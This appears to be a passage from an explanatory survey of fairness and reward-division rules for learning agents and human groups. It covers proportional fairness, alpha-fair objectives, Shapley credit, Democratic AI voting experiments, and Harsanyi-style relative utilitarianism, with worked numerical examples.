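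The formula can't be applied directly to the Prisoner's Dilemma with T = 4, R = 3, P = 1 and S = 0, because log 0 is undefined. Adding 1 to every payoff gives a threshold of log(5/4)/log(4/1) = 0.16, while adding 10 gives 0.28. For agents that add payoffs instead of logarithms, the threshold is (T − R)/(R − S) = 1/3 whatever the constant. Logarithms reduce the altruism needed for cooperation because they give more weight to a badly exploited player's loss, but the size of the reduction depends on the constant added.

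The threshold also shows only that mutual cooperation is stable once it exists. With 1 added to every payoff, mutual defection is also stable until c reaches log(P/S)/log(T/P) = 0.76, so two learning agents could settle into either pattern when c is between 0.16 and 0.76.

### Proportional fairness in Cleanup

Xu and colleagues then applied the idea to Cleanup, replacing payoffs with expected returns. Seven agents, each with its own neural networks and an 11 × 11 view, played episodes of 100 steps. The episodes were kept short so that agents starting near the apples had an advantage over those starting near the river. Agents trained on the sum of logarithms ate about 120 apples, compared with about 40 for agents trained on the plain sum, and divided them far more evenly.

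The logarithm probably helps because it changes the learning signal. Each agent's update divides the effect on every agent's return by the expected value of that return. When two agents eat nearly all the apples, an extra apple therefore counts for much more if it goes to an agent that usually gets none. This gives the idle agents a stronger incentive to try harvesting.

The comparison used c = 1, which a second set of runs showed to be the worst setting for Xu and colleagues' method. In those runs, agents with c = 0.7 ate the most apples, while fully altruistic agents (c = 1) ate significantly fewer and divided them less evenly. The total also dropped at c = 0.2, where agents had little reason to coordinate their cleaning. The Gini coefficient stayed between about 0.05 and 0.2 throughout. Some self-interest helped, presumably because an agent that partly pursues its own apples can more easily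 learn which of its actions produce them.

Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not proved that training settles at an equilibrium. Nor have they shown that the guarantees of the update rule in their best-performing algorithm still hold when it is combined with the fair objective. They also note that apples grew back fast enough that seven agents put little pressure on the supply, so the experiment provides little evidence about scarcity.

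In June 2026 the same researchers repeated the comparison with a stronger learning algorithm in *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning*. Agents update one after another in random order, each taking account of the updates before it. The paper proves that the α-fair objective never falls during this training, and that any joint policy the training converges to is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no agent could raise the shared objective by changing its policy alone. The proof covers an exact version of the algorithm in which agents observe everything, and the practical versions only approximate it. An equilibrium can also be a poor one, because escaping a bad division of roles may require two agents to change at once.

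The experiments compared α = 0.5, 1 and 1.5 with the plain sum in episodes of 500 steps. In Harvest, the α-fair agents seemed to eat slightly more apples than those trained on the sum, and divided the apples more evenly. In Cleanup, a higher α also generally led to more equal outcomes, but the α-fair agents ate only minimally more apples. The 2026 conference method seemed to do better there than the new one.

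Much of the earlier difference between 120 and 40 apples probably came from the learning method, because agents trained on the sum were no longer far behind when they used a stronger algorithm. There is stronger evidence that maximising the sum leads to unequal roles. Under the sum, five of the seven agents in Xu and colleagues' runs did not learn to harvest, and the later agents trained on the sum were also less equal. In Cleanup, unequal roles mean unequal returns, because an agent earns only from the apples it eats itself. This need not be true where harvesters can share what they pick.

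Performance dropped significantly during tuning when α was above 1, and in Cleanup one of the two algorithms had sudden drops in the number of apples at α = 1.5. The paper attributes this to the objective depending almost entirely on the worst-off agents when α is high. If those agents fail to explore, the learning signal becomes erratic for every agent. Maximin depends only on the worst-off agent, so a designer who favours it in principle may still get better results from a moderate α.

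### The reason an agent is worse off

All these functions take only a list of returns, so they favour the agent with a return of 2 over the agent with 12 whether the first agent cleaned the river all day, had a bad starting position or did nothing. This causes no difficulty in the RAWL·E experiment, because the worst-off agents are poor through having bad plots or being unable to reach most berries, not through lack of effort. The experiment therefore can't show what maximin would do for an agent that is poor because it made little effort.

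Cleanup is a harder case because the cleaning can also be shared unequally. Xu and colleagues calculate the Gini coefficient from the apples each agent eats. If two agents eat 17 apples each and only one of them cleans, the coefficient is 0, and moving apples from one to the other can't increase the sum of logarithms. The June 2026 paper counts cleaning actions only for the group as a whole, about 200 per episode by the end of training. Neither paper reports how evenly the agents shared the cleaning.

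A defender of priority can accept this result, on the grounds that an agent in a bad position needs help whatever put it there. A designer who thinks the reason matters can instead give each agent a weight and maximise

Σ wᵢ log uᵢ

When agents divide a fixed amount, this rule divides it in proportion to their weights. With M units to divide between A and B, the rule gives A the amount x that satisfies w_A/x = w_B/(M − x), so x = M × w_A/(w_A + w_B).

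In the need case, A needs 10 units of charge, B needs 5, and there are 15 to share. Equality, maximin and the unweighted Nash product all favour an equal split. A weighted Nash product, with weights of 2 for A and 1 for B, gives A 10 units and B 5, which meets both needs. The same weights would produce the same split if A had worked twice as long as B. If A had only been lucky, the designer would use equal weights, and each agent would get 7.5 units.

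Weights also change the ranking of the other policies. If B did the cleaning and receives three times A's weight, policy 4 replaces policy 2 as the best of the four.

Weighting A and B differently makes the function no longer impartial. It can also violate the Pigou–Dalton principle. With a weight of 2 for A and 1 for B, moving 2 units from A to B turns (10, 5) into (8, 7) and lowers the score. The function no longer meets Zimmer and colleagues' definition of fairness, and they leave relaxing impartiality to future work.

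The weights also have less effect as α rises. In the α-fair family, the ratio of A's share to B's is (w_A/w_B)^(1/α). With weights of 2 and 1, A gets twice as much as B at α = 1, 1.41 times as much at α = 2 and 1.07 times as much at α = 10. Under maximin, weights of this kind have no effect on the division. To give them one, the designer would have to divide each agent's return by its weight before comparing the returns.

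The welfare function does not determine the weights. A designer could set them before training when they represent needs that don't change, such as how much charge a robot uses, but effort depends on what the agents learn to do. If the designer doubles A's weight beforehand, expecting A to clean, A keeps that weight even if it learns to leave the cleaning to B. To reward effort, the designer has to make the weight depend on how much cleaning A does.

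## Reward in proportion to contribution

If the reward is to follow the work an agent actually does, the simplest rule is that each agent's share of the reward should equal its share of the contribution. With returns u₁, u₂, … and contributions c₁, c₂, …, the rule requires

uᵢ / Σu = cᵢ / Σc

Reward in proportion to contribution uses Adams's ratio of outcome to input, with contribution as the only input. Proportional fairness, despite its name, is a different rule that maximises the Nash product regardless of who contributed what.

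A gets 6 times as much as B under policy 1, 2.8 times as much under policy 2, 2.3 times as much under policy 3 and the same amount under policy 4. If the agents contributed in the ratio 6:1, the rule selects policy 1. If they contributed 3:1, it selects policy 2, which comes closest to that ratio, and if they contributed equally, it selects policy 4. Proportional fairness selects policy 2 in all three cases.

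The ratio of two agents' rewards depends on how contribution is measured, which the formula does not specify. Suppose A carries six times as many apples as B and works three times as long, but neither can carry any unless the other holds a gate open. The ratio is 6:1 if contribution means apples carried, 3:1 if it means time worked, and 1:1 if it means how much the group would lose without the agent.

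The rule also doesn't account for the size of the total, since a split of (1.2, 0.2) is as proportional as (12, 2). A designer can deal with this by letting the agents produce as much as they can and then dividing the total in proportion to contribution.

### When claims exceed the supply

Agents' contributions can entitle them to more in total than is available. Suppose three robots have earned 100, 200 and 300 units of charge, but the station holds only 200. Economists call this a claims problem, and proportional division is one of several ways to solve it.

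| Rule | Claim of 100 | Claim of 200 | Claim of 300 | Principle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proportional division | 33 | 67 | 100 | Every unit of claim counts equally |
| Equal awards | 67 | 67 | 67 | Everyone receives the same, up to their claim |
| Equal losses | 0 | 50 | 150 | Everyone gives up the same, up to their claim |

Under equal losses, the robots have to give up 400 units in total. An equal split would take about 133 from each, which is more than the first robot's claim of 100, so the first robot gives up its whole claim and the other two give up 150 each.

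Proportional fairness produces the equal awards here, not the proportional division, unless the designer weights each robot's logarithm by its claim.

Under proportional division, a claimant can't gain by splitting its claim among several identities or by merging it with others. This is especially relevant to software, which is easy to copy. Suppose the robot with a claim of 300 presents itself as three robots with claims of 100. Proportional division still gives it 100 in total. Equal awards would give each of the five claimants 40, raising the robot's total from 67 to 120. Equal losses would reduce its total from 150 to 60, which gives robots a reason to merge their claims instead.

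### The Shapley value

In a claims problem, each agent's claim is already known. But when agents produce something together, the designer first has to work out how much each one contributed. In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a method for this based on what every possible group of agents, or coalition, could produce.

Suppose A alone produces 6, B alone produces 0, and together they produce 14. If A starts and B joins, A adds 6 and B adds 8. If B starts and A joins, B adds 0 and A adds 14. The Shapley value averages over the two orders, so A gets (6 + 14)/2 = 10 and B gets (8 + 0)/2 = 4. Splitting the 14 in proportion to what each produces alone would have given A all of it.

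With n agents, the average covers every order in which they could join. If v(C) is what coalition C produces, agent i's value is

φᵢ = Σ |C|! (n − |C| − 1)! / n! × [v(C with i) − v(C)]

where the sum runs over all coalitions C without i, including the empty one. The factor in front is the share of orders in which exactly the members of C come before i.

*Understanding Action Effects through Instrumental Empowerment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the usual justification, which is that no other method has all four of these properties:

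- **Efficiency.** The values add up to what the whole group produces. This differs from the Pareto condition of the same name.
- **Symmetry.** Agents that add the same to every coalition get the same.
- **Null player.** An agent that adds nothing to any coalition gets nothing.
- **Additivity.** An agent's value for two tasks together is the sum of its values for each.

Policy 1 also produces 14, so if A could hand 2 units to B, the outcome would match the Shapley division of 10 and 4. If returns can't be transferred, policy 3 comes closest to the ratio of 10 to 4.

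### Credit among learning agents

Research on cooperating agents mostly uses the Shapley value to improve learning. Shapley methods give each agent its own share of the team's estimated value as a training signal, to avoid the lazy agent problem. *Shapley Machine* (2025) traces the approach to SQDDPG, a 2020 algorithm, and its successor SHAQ. The shares are meant to improve the team's performance, and an agent with a large share doesn't necessarily receive more of anything it can use.

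The main obstacle to calculating the Shapley value is the number of coalitions, which doubles with each added agent. Seven agents form 128 coalitions, counting the empty one, and 20 agents form more than a million. The designer also rarely sees what three of the seven would have produced alone, so the algorithm has to estimate it. *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) links the unstable training of earlier methods to the many coalition values they have to learn. That paper and *Shapley Machine* instead train the credits to satisfy Shapley's properties, without calculating the formula. Both present this only as a possible way to make training more stable.

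Language models that work in teams raise the same problem. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) proposes training them with Shapley-style credit. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) studies a planner that directs several worker agents, and finds that estimating every agent's credit is computationally intractable. Its method therefore masks one worker's part of a completed run and counts the drop in reward as that worker's credit. The planner's credit is a multiple of the workers' average credit, with negative credits counted as 0.

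This shortcut needs only one comparison per agent, but it loses some of the properties that justify the Shapley value. In the example, removing A lowers output by 14 and removing B lowers it by 8, so the credits add up to 22 when the team produced 14. If either agent could have produced all 14 alone, removing one wouldn't lower output and both credits would be 0, while the Shapley value would give each agent 7.

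### A rule that people voted for

*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) trained a program to divide the proceeds of contributions made by people. Groups of four played an investment game for ten rounds. In each round, one "head" player received 10 coins, and three "tail" players each received the same number, from 2 to 10. Each player chose how many coins to put into a common fund and kept the rest. The fund grew by 60% before a rule divided it among the players.

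Koster and colleagues compared three standard rules. The *strict egalitarian* rule divides the fund equally. The other two reward players in proportion to their contribution. The *libertarian* rule measures contribution in coins and pays each player 1.6 times what they contributed. The *liberal egalitarian* rule divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of their coins that each player contributed, which resembles Roemer's correction for circumstances.

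Suppose the head player contributes 5 of 10 coins, and the tail players each contribute both of their coins. The fund grows from 11 to 17.6 coins.

| Rule | Paid to the head player | Paid to each tail player | Head player's total, with the 5 coins kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 4.4 | 4.4 | 9.4 |
| Libertarian | 8 | 3.2 | 13 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 2.5 | 5.0 | 7.5 |

A head player could keep all 10 coins and end with at least 10, so this contribution was worthwhile only under the libertarian rule. In a first experiment with 756 people, head players' contributions fell over time under the strict egalitarian rule and rose under the libertarian one. Under the liberal egalitarian rule, tail players quickly learned to contribute, but head players with poorer companions did not increase their contributions, which left less to share.

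To find a more popular rule, Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how people had played in earlier games. They also modelled how people vote, after finding that a player's payout divided by their coins was the best predictor. A second program then learned to divide the fund to win as many simulated votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule. New groups of people then played under the learned rule and a rival, and voted for the one they wanted to play again.

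The learned rule beat every competing rule overall. It mostly pays players according to the fraction of their coins they contribute, but returns almost nothing to those who contribute less than about half.

| Rival | Votes for the learned rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Rule trained on simulated players who only maximise their own return | 57.2% |
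| People trained to divide the fund | 62.4% |

The learned rule lost its advantage over the liberal egalitarian rule when endowments were most unequal, with the tail players having 2 or 4 coins. In those games it got 47.4% of the votes, which is not reliably different from half.

Poorer players outnumbered the head player three to one, so a rule could have tried to win by paying them most of the fund. The program trained on self-interested simulated players did roughly that, but the real head players soon stopped contributing, and everyone ended up with less. The learned rule was therefore popular partly because it kept the richest player contributing.

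The votes are weaker evidence that the rule is fair. People voted on rules that affected their own earnings, and Koster and colleagues acknowledge that majority voting can favour the majority at the minority's expense. The voting model may also have pushed the program towards its solution, because the model counts a coin paid to a player with 2 coins five times as much as a coin paid to a player with 10. Endowments were also random, so it is easy to argue that nobody should profit from them. Players who had earned their 10 coins might have voted differently.

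Saetra et al. (2022), in *Avoid diluting democracy by algorithms*, object to the name "Democratic AI" because they consider the method essentially experimental economics combined with machine learning. Koster and colleagues describe the method as a way to develop policies, and they reject letting programs make policy decisions without people.

### When proportional rewards shut people out

In the investment game, players received new coins every round. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour* (2024), Koster, Pîslar and colleagues studied a harder case in which players can contribute only what the rule has just given them. Four players share a pool of 200 units. Each round, the rule allocates units to the players, who keep some and return the rest. The returned units grow by 140%.

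Under the proportional rule, a player's next allocation depends on the amount they returned in the last round, so small differences compound. Suppose A always returns 80% of what it receives and B returns 40%. They start with equal amounts, but A receives twice as much as B in the second round, four times as much in the third and eight times as much in the fourth. A player who returns nothing gets nothing from then on, so they can never contribute again. If allocations were instead proportional to the fraction returned, A would get twice as much as B in every round.

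The experiment included 160 groups, with 40 groups playing under each of four rules for up to 40 rounds.

- **Equal shares.** The pool usually collapsed because players could keep their units without losing their share. Only 5% of groups lasted to the end.
- **An even mix of equal and proportional shares.** 30% of groups lasted, all with four active players, but total earnings were low.
- **Proportional shares.** 60% lasted, but never with all four players still active. The Gini coefficient of earnings was just under 0.4.
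- **A learned rule.** 65% lasted, and in more than half of those all four players were still active. Total earnings were about 150% higher than under the proportional rule, and the Gini coefficient was just over 0.2.

Koster and colleagues trained the learned rule only to maximise total earnings. It was more generous when the pool was fuller, and it excluded players often but briefly, so they could start contributing again. Equality resulted from keeping people in the game. A simpler rule based on the same idea performed about as well and was more popular with players.

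A simulation with a different structure supports the same diagnosis. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (Oin, Zou and Wang, 2026) places individuals in a network where each contributes to its own pool and its neighbours' pools. Individuals with too few resources can't contribute. Equal division reduces cooperation to almost nothing, while proportional division keeps it at about half, with a Gini coefficient of 0.65. A learned planner achieves nearly full cooperation with a coefficient of about 0.3. It protects individuals with few connections from poverty, rewards those with a moderate number for contributing, and redistributes from the best connected. The individuals change strategies by a fixed mathematical rule, so the result describes the structure of the problem, not how people would respond.

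### Teams with unequal skills

In a team, the designer can distribute the work itself. In *Fairness and Efficiency in Human-Agent Teams*, Chang, Baraka and colleagues (2025) had a simulated robot assign cookie-decorating tasks to two teammates, a participant and a program that the participant believed to be a person. An efficient version of the robot assigned tasks to maximise output, while a fair version tried to match both teammates' assignments equally well to their skills and preferences.

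The simulation predicted that the fair robot would score the maximum of 7 for overall fairness, but six participants rated it 3.33 on average and the efficient robot 2.67. More skilled participants wanted more of the tasks they were best at, and the fair robot gave them fewer to balance the team.

Chang and colleagues then switched to a measure based on Adams's ratio of outcome to input. The outcome is how much a person likes the tasks they receive, and the input is the sum of their skill scores. The robot's new reward weights efficiency at 0.7 and keeping the two ratios close at 0.3. Seven new participants, each the more skilled member of their team, rated this robot 5.00 for overall fairness and the efficient one 4.86. They rated it clearly higher for respecting preferences (5.14 against 3.71), and their teams decorated an average of 14.5 cookies with it, compared with 16.3 with the efficient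 robot.

With so few participants, Chang and colleagues ran no statistical tests, and the difference in overall fairness is tiny. The measure also isn't proportional to contribution. A skilled person has a high input score even if they do little, so the measure gives people more of what they like for their skill rather than their work. The less skilled teammate was a program, so it had no opinion to report. In an earlier study that Chang and colleagues cite, weaker players thought it was unfair to get at most a quarter of the turns, while stronger players thought this was fair. Both groups thought it was fair for weaker players to get a third.

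Ekpo, La and colleagues (2025), in *Skill-Aligned Fairness in Multi-Agent Learning for Collaboration in Healthcare*, treat extra work for skilled agents as a risk of burnout. In their simulated hospital, the team's reward at each step falls by λ times

αL₁ + (1 − α)L₂

L₁ is the Gini coefficient of the number of tasks each agent does. L₂ is 1 minus the ratio of the summed skill of the agents who did the tasks to what that sum would be if the best agent had done each one.

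For example, suppose three agents have skills of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 at each of three tasks. If each does one task, L₁ is 0 and L₂ is 1 − 1.8/2.7 = 0.33. If the best agent does all three, L₁ is 0.67 and L₂ is 0. Sharing the work has the smaller penalty only when α is above 1/3.

The experiments don't settle whether this is a good compromise. In one comparison, agents trained with α = 0.7 succeeded 13% of the time, against 6% with α = 0 and 5% with α = 1, so a mixture did better than either aim alone. But Jiang and Lu's FEN, a method for equal outcomes, succeeded 15% of the time without considering skill. With a stronger penalty and agents that specialised in different tasks, FEN succeeded 43% of the time and the mixture 11%, although FEN's results varied greatly across its four runs. Ekpo and colleagues also call α = 0 the workload-only setting, but their formula makes it the skill-only setting,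 so it's unclear which aim their main baseline represents.

The participants in Chang's study saw tasks they were good at as an opportunity, while Ekpo and colleagues see them as a burden that can exhaust the best agent. The same assignment can therefore over-reward a skilled agent on the first view and exploit it on the second. A designer who wants reward to match contribution first has to decide whether to count a task as reward or as contribution.

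### The cleaner that harvests nothing

Suppose one agent in Cleanup spends the whole episode removing waste, and four others pick the 20 apples that grow as a result. If contribution means apples picked, the cleaner gets no reward. Training would teach it to stop cleaning, and apples would stop growing. If contribution means waste removed, the cleaner gets the entire reward and the other four get nothing.

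The Shapley value handles this better because it counts both activities by their effect. Suppose each harvester picks 5 apples if someone cleans and none otherwise. In a random order, an average of two of the four harvesters come before the cleaner, so the cleaner adds 10 apples on average. Each harvester has an even chance of coming after the cleaner and adding 5 apples, so its value is 2.5. The cleaner is therefore credited with half of the 20 apples, although it picks none.

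However, the Shapley value gives more credit to agents that are harder to replace, even if they don't work harder. Suppose a second agent cleans as much as the first, although one cleaner would have been enough. The first cleaner's value falls from 10 to 3.3, even though it does the same work as before. The second cleaner also gets 3.3, and each harvester's value rises to 3.3.

Lower credit works as an incentive, because the group doesn't need two cleaners and it encourages one of them to do something else. But it poorly reflects what the cleaners deserve if neither could have known that the other would clean. The division is also unstable, because one cleaner and the four harvesters could produce all 20 apples without the other cleaner, but together they get only 16.7. *A Historical Interaction-Enhanced Shapley Policy Gradient Algorithm for Multi-Agent Credit Assignment* (2025) relies on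 a theorem that rules out such cases, but the theorem assumes that an agent never adds less to a larger group than to a smaller one, which is false when there is a spare cleaner.

A designer can add 10 to the cleaner's reward, which may be enough to keep it cleaning, but this doesn't give it any apples. If the cleaner needs apples as fuel, the designer would have to let harvesters pass apples to it or have the agents take turns cleaning and harvesting.

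### The agent that can contribute little

An agent may contribute little because its role doesn't allow more, like a tail player with 2 coins or a robot stationed where there is seldom anything to do. Strict proportionality gives such an agent a small reward however hard it tries. One defence is that the rule only covers what agents produce together, and a separate rule should deal with need. But the two are hard to separate when an agent's reward today determines what it can contribute tomorrow, as it did for the players shut out of the common pool.

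A designer can guarantee everyone a minimum and divide the rest by contribution. With 14 units, a minimum of 3 each and contributions in a 6:1 ratio, A gets 9.9 and B gets 4.1. The designer then has to justify the size of the minimum. A mixture won't necessarily work well, since the even mix in the common-pool experiment produced low earnings.

The liberal egalitarian rule instead measures contribution against capacity. A tail player who contributes 2 of 2 coins gets as much credit as a head player who contributes 10 of 10. This works in the investment game because everyone can see how many coins each player has. A learning agent's capacity is harder to observe, and the rule gives agents a reason to hide it. An agent that could contribute 10 but appears able to contribute only 2 gets full credit for contributing 2.

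## Comparing agents by their place in their own range

A rule that gives full credit to a player who contributes 2 of 2 coins compares the player with its own maximum, not with the other players. A designer can treat returns the same way and measure how far each agent has come from its worst possible return towards its best. Most of the rules so far instead assume that a return of 5 means the same for A as for B, although nothing in the agents' behaviour shows this.

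### What choices between gambles reveal

In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed how to measure preferences with gambles. If an individual's choices between gambles meet a few consistency conditions, each outcome has a utility, a number such that the individual always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. An agent that maximises its expected return fits this description, with the return as its utility.

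Agent B gets a return of 0 if the agents follow no joint policy, 3.6 under policy 2 and 5 under policy 4. It is therefore indifferent between policy 2 and a gamble with a 72% chance of policy 4 and a 28% chance of no joint policy, because 0.72 × 5 = 3.6. B would make the same choices if the returns were 0, 36 and 50, or 100, 136 and 150, so its choices don't determine the unit or the zero point of its utility.

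As a result, we can't tell from these utilities alone whether B's step from 3.6 to 5 is larger or smaller than A's step from 9 to 10. Similarly, MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2020) explain in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons* that such utilities alone give no meaning to the claim that the difference between coffee and tea is twice as great for Alice as the difference between beer and vodka is for Bob.

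Yet most fairness rules depend on such comparisons. The table shows what happens to the four joint policies when a programmer multiplies all of B's rewards by ten.

| Joint policy | Original returns | Total | Gap | Returns with B's multiplied by ten | Total | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (12, 2) | **14** | 10 | (12, 20) | 32 | **8** |
| 2 | (10, 3.6) | 13.6 | 6.4 | (10, 36) | 46 | 26 |
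| 3 | (9, 3.9) | 12.9 | 5.1 | (9, 39) | 48 | 30 |
| 4 | (5, 5) | 10 | **0** | (5, 50) | **55** | 45 |

Policy 4 now has the largest total instead of policy 1, and policy 1 has the smallest gap instead of policy 4, although the actual outcomes are the same. Maximin also now selects policy 1 instead of policy 4. The Nash product still selects policy 2, but using it requires agreement on a zero point.

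### Range normalisation

Range normalisation removes both the unit and the zero point. For an agent with return u, whose worst possible return is m and whose best is M, the normalised return is

(u − m) / (M − m)

Multiplying all the agent's returns by ten multiplies the top and bottom of this fraction by ten, and a constant added to every return cancels out. In the running example, A's returns range from 0 to 12 and B's from 0 to 5.

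| Joint policy | A, normalised | B, normalised | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.40 | 1.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.83 | 0.72 | **1.55** | 0.72 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.78 | 1.53 | **0.75** |
| 4 | 0.42 | 1 | 1.42 | 0.42 |

Relative utilitarianism, as economists call the rule that maximises the normalised sum, selects policy 2. One point for B is a fifth of its range and one point for A is a twelfth, so a point for B counts as much as 2.4 points for A. Policy 1 has the largest weighted total if a point for B counts as much as fewer than 1.25 points for A, policy 2 from 1.25 to 3.33, policy 3 from 3.33 to 3.64, and policy 4 above that.

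Maximising the normalised minimum selects policy 3. This is close to a solution that Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed in 1975 for bargaining between two people. Their solution measures each person's gain over what they would get without an agreement, as a fraction of the most they could gain. It gives both people the same fraction and makes that fraction as large as possible. If A and B can also agree to choose a policy at random, they should follow policy 3 with probability 79% and policy 2 otherwise, which gives each of them 77% of its range.

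Kalai and Smorodinsky justified their solution with an axiom about new options. If more results become possible but each bargainer's best and worst results stay the same, nobody should end up with less. Maximizing the Nash product can violate this axiom. Suppose the possible results are (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.75, 0.75) and gambles between them. Both rules select (0.75, 0.75). If (1, 0.7) also becomes possible, the Nash rule selects it, and the second bargainer falls from 0.75 to 0.7. Kalai and Smorodinsky's solution gives both bargainers 0.77.

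Sprumont's *On relative egalitarianism* (2012) turns the same idea into a ranking of all options for any number of people. The rule, relative egalitarianism, applies leximin to normalised utilities. It differs from relative utilitarianism when two agents want the same indivisible thing. Giving it to A yields utilities of (1, 0), giving it to B yields (0, 1), and tossing a coin gives each an expected 0.5. All three sum to 1, so relative utilitarianism ranks them equally, while relative egalitarianism ranks the coin toss highest.

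Sprumont derives his rule from five axioms. Three are common in social choice: the Pareto principle, anonymity and separability. The fourth, preference for compromise, applies when two options divide the group and nobody is indifferent between them. If a third option is better for each person than the one they like less, but no better than the one they prefer, society should rank it at least as high as whichever of the two it ranks lower. Under the fifth axiom, adding new options doesn't change the ranking of the old ones unless it changes somebody's best or worst option.

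The rule favors compromise so strongly that it ranks (0.01, 0.01) above both (1, 0) and (0, 1), even though (0.01, 0.01) leaves each agent barely better off than its worst result would. Sprumont acknowledges that a compromise, as he defines it, can be this poor.

### Harsanyi's theorem and the missing weights

The argument for adding normalised utilities starts from a theorem that Harsanyi published in 1955. It assumes that every individual's preferences over gambles meet the conditions for expected utility, and that society's preferences do too. It also assumes the Pareto condition, applied to preferences over gambles instead of returns. Harsanyi proved that society must then rank gambles by a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

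w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ

If a society's preferences meet the conditions and it is indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1), it must also be indifferent between either outcome and a coin toss to choose one. Sprumont's rule can rank the coin toss above either outcome because he doesn't require society's preferences to meet those conditions. The choice between relative utilitarianism and relative egalitarianism therefore depends partly on whether a chance of getting something is valuable even to the agent that loses the toss.

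Harsanyi's theorem does not determine the weights. Any exchange rate between A's and B's returns satisfies his assumptions, so any of the four policies can rank first.

Sen and the economist John Weymark raised a deeper objection. The square root of an agent's expected return ranks gambles the same way the expected return does, so both represent its preferences equally well. If the square root measures the agent's welfare, then adding up expected returns does not add up welfare. Harsanyi's theorem therefore doesn't establish utilitarianism without a separate reason to treat expected utility as welfare.

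Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, answer the objection with an explicit value judgement. They use probabilities to measure how strongly an individual prefers one option to another. For A, policy 2 is as good as an 83% chance of its best outcome, and policy 3 is as good as a 75% chance, so A prefers policy 2 with a strength of 0.83 − 0.75 = 0.08. B prefers policy 3 with a strength of 0.78 − 0.72 = 0.06. Karni and Weymark then stipulate that these strengths are comparable between individuals.

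Their derivation uses four axioms.

- **Expected utility.** Individuals and society all rank gambles by expected utility. Together with the next axiom, this makes the social ranking a weighted sum.
- **Strong Pareto.** This is the same Pareto condition as in Harsanyi's theorem, and it makes every weight positive.
- **Independent prospects.** For each individual, there are two gambles between which only that individual has a preference. This makes the weights unique.
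- **Impartiality.** If two individuals have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent, society is indifferent too. This makes the weights equal.

Suppose a change raises A's normalised utility by d and lowers B's by d. The social sum then changes by w_A d − w_B d. Impartiality requires this to be 0, so w_A = w_B. The same argument works for every pair of individuals, so all the weights are equal, and the result is relative utilitarianism.

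Dhillon and Mertens (1999), in *Relative Utilitarianism*, had reached the same rule by weakening the axioms of the economist Kenneth Arrow. Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings satisfies a short list of reasonable conditions. One of these, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires society's ranking of two options to depend only on how individuals rank those two. This excludes range normalisation, which uses each individual's best and worst options to measure the others.

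Dhillon and Mertens keep a much weaker independence axiom, which allows society to ignore an option only if everyone considers it equivalent to some gamble over the others. They add anonymity, which makes the result independent of who holds which preferences, and a weak form of monotonicity, which makes society respond to individual preferences in the right direction. They also require continuity, so that small changes in preferences don't cause jumps in the social ranking. Börgers and Choo (2017) point out in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism* that without continuity, an individual's weight could depend on how many others have the same preferences.

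In their own derivation, Börgers and Choo study the rate at which a planner trades one individual's normalised utility for another's.

- **Separability.** The rate between two individuals depends only on the preferences of those two. A planner can't give someone extra weight for belonging to a minority.
- **Invariance.** The rate stays the same if individuals change their minds only about options that everyone considers equivalent to gambles over the others. Combined with separability, this stops a planner from giving someone less weight for having bad taste.
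- **Anonymity.** The planner treats individuals symmetrically, so every rate is 1.

Börgers and Choo's proof needs at least three individuals and more than six times as many options as individuals, so it doesn't cover A and B, but Karni and Weymark's does. Börgers and Choo show what a planner's choices reveal if the planner satisfies the axioms, but they don't argue that a planner should satisfy them.

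### Rules that differ only in their unit

In the working paper *Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (August 2026), Caradonna and Raines treat normalisation as a choice of unit. They look for a kind of change that can vary in amount and that raises everyone's utility by the same number. For example, if an extra dollar always raises everyone's utility by 1, the dollar is a common unit.

With gambles, the change can be a shift in probabilities. Caradonna and Raines consider individuals who maximise expected utility over money prizes and prefer more money to less. Different shifts lead to different welfare functions.

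| Shift that serves as the unit | Resulting rule |
|---|---|
| A fixed amount of probability moves between prizes in a way that everyone likes | Harsanyi's weighted sum, with weights that depend on the shift |
| Probability moves from the lowest prize to the highest | Relative utilitarianism |
| The chances of all prizes except the lowest grow by the same percentage | The sum of logarithms, and so the Nash product |

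If the individuals' preferences are varied enough, these three rules and combinations of them are the only ones with a common unit. Caradonna and Raines also prove that a planner who relies on a common unit, and otherwise accepts Arrow's conditions and anonymity, must add up the resulting utilities. The rules therefore differ only in which utilities the planner adds.

In the running example, the choice of unit changes which policy has the largest sum. Moving probability from no joint policy to policy 4 benefits A and B by 5 points each. If that shift is the unit, a point for A counts as much as a point for B, and policy 1 has the largest sum. Moving probability to policy 1 instead benefits A by 12 points and B by 2. If that shift is the unit, a point for B counts as much as 6 points for A, and policy 4 has the largest sum. Both units are consistent, and the theorem gives no reason to prefer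 one.

Some groups have no common unit. For example, two individuals have none if every change that helps one harms the other, because no shift raises both utilities. Caradonna and Raines treat their result as a test of whether a planner can consistently use a common scale, not as a measure of how people feel.

### Options that nobody chooses

Suppose a fifth joint policy becomes available that gives A 24 and B 0. B's range stays the same, while A's now runs from 0 to 24.

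| Joint policy | A, normalised | B, normalised | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (12, 2) | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| 2 (10, 3.6) | 0.42 | 0.72 | 1.14 | **0.42** |
| 3 (9, 3.9) | 0.38 | 0.78 | 1.16 | 0.38 |
| 4 (5, 5) | 0.21 | 1 | **1.21** | 0.21 |
| 5 (24, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |

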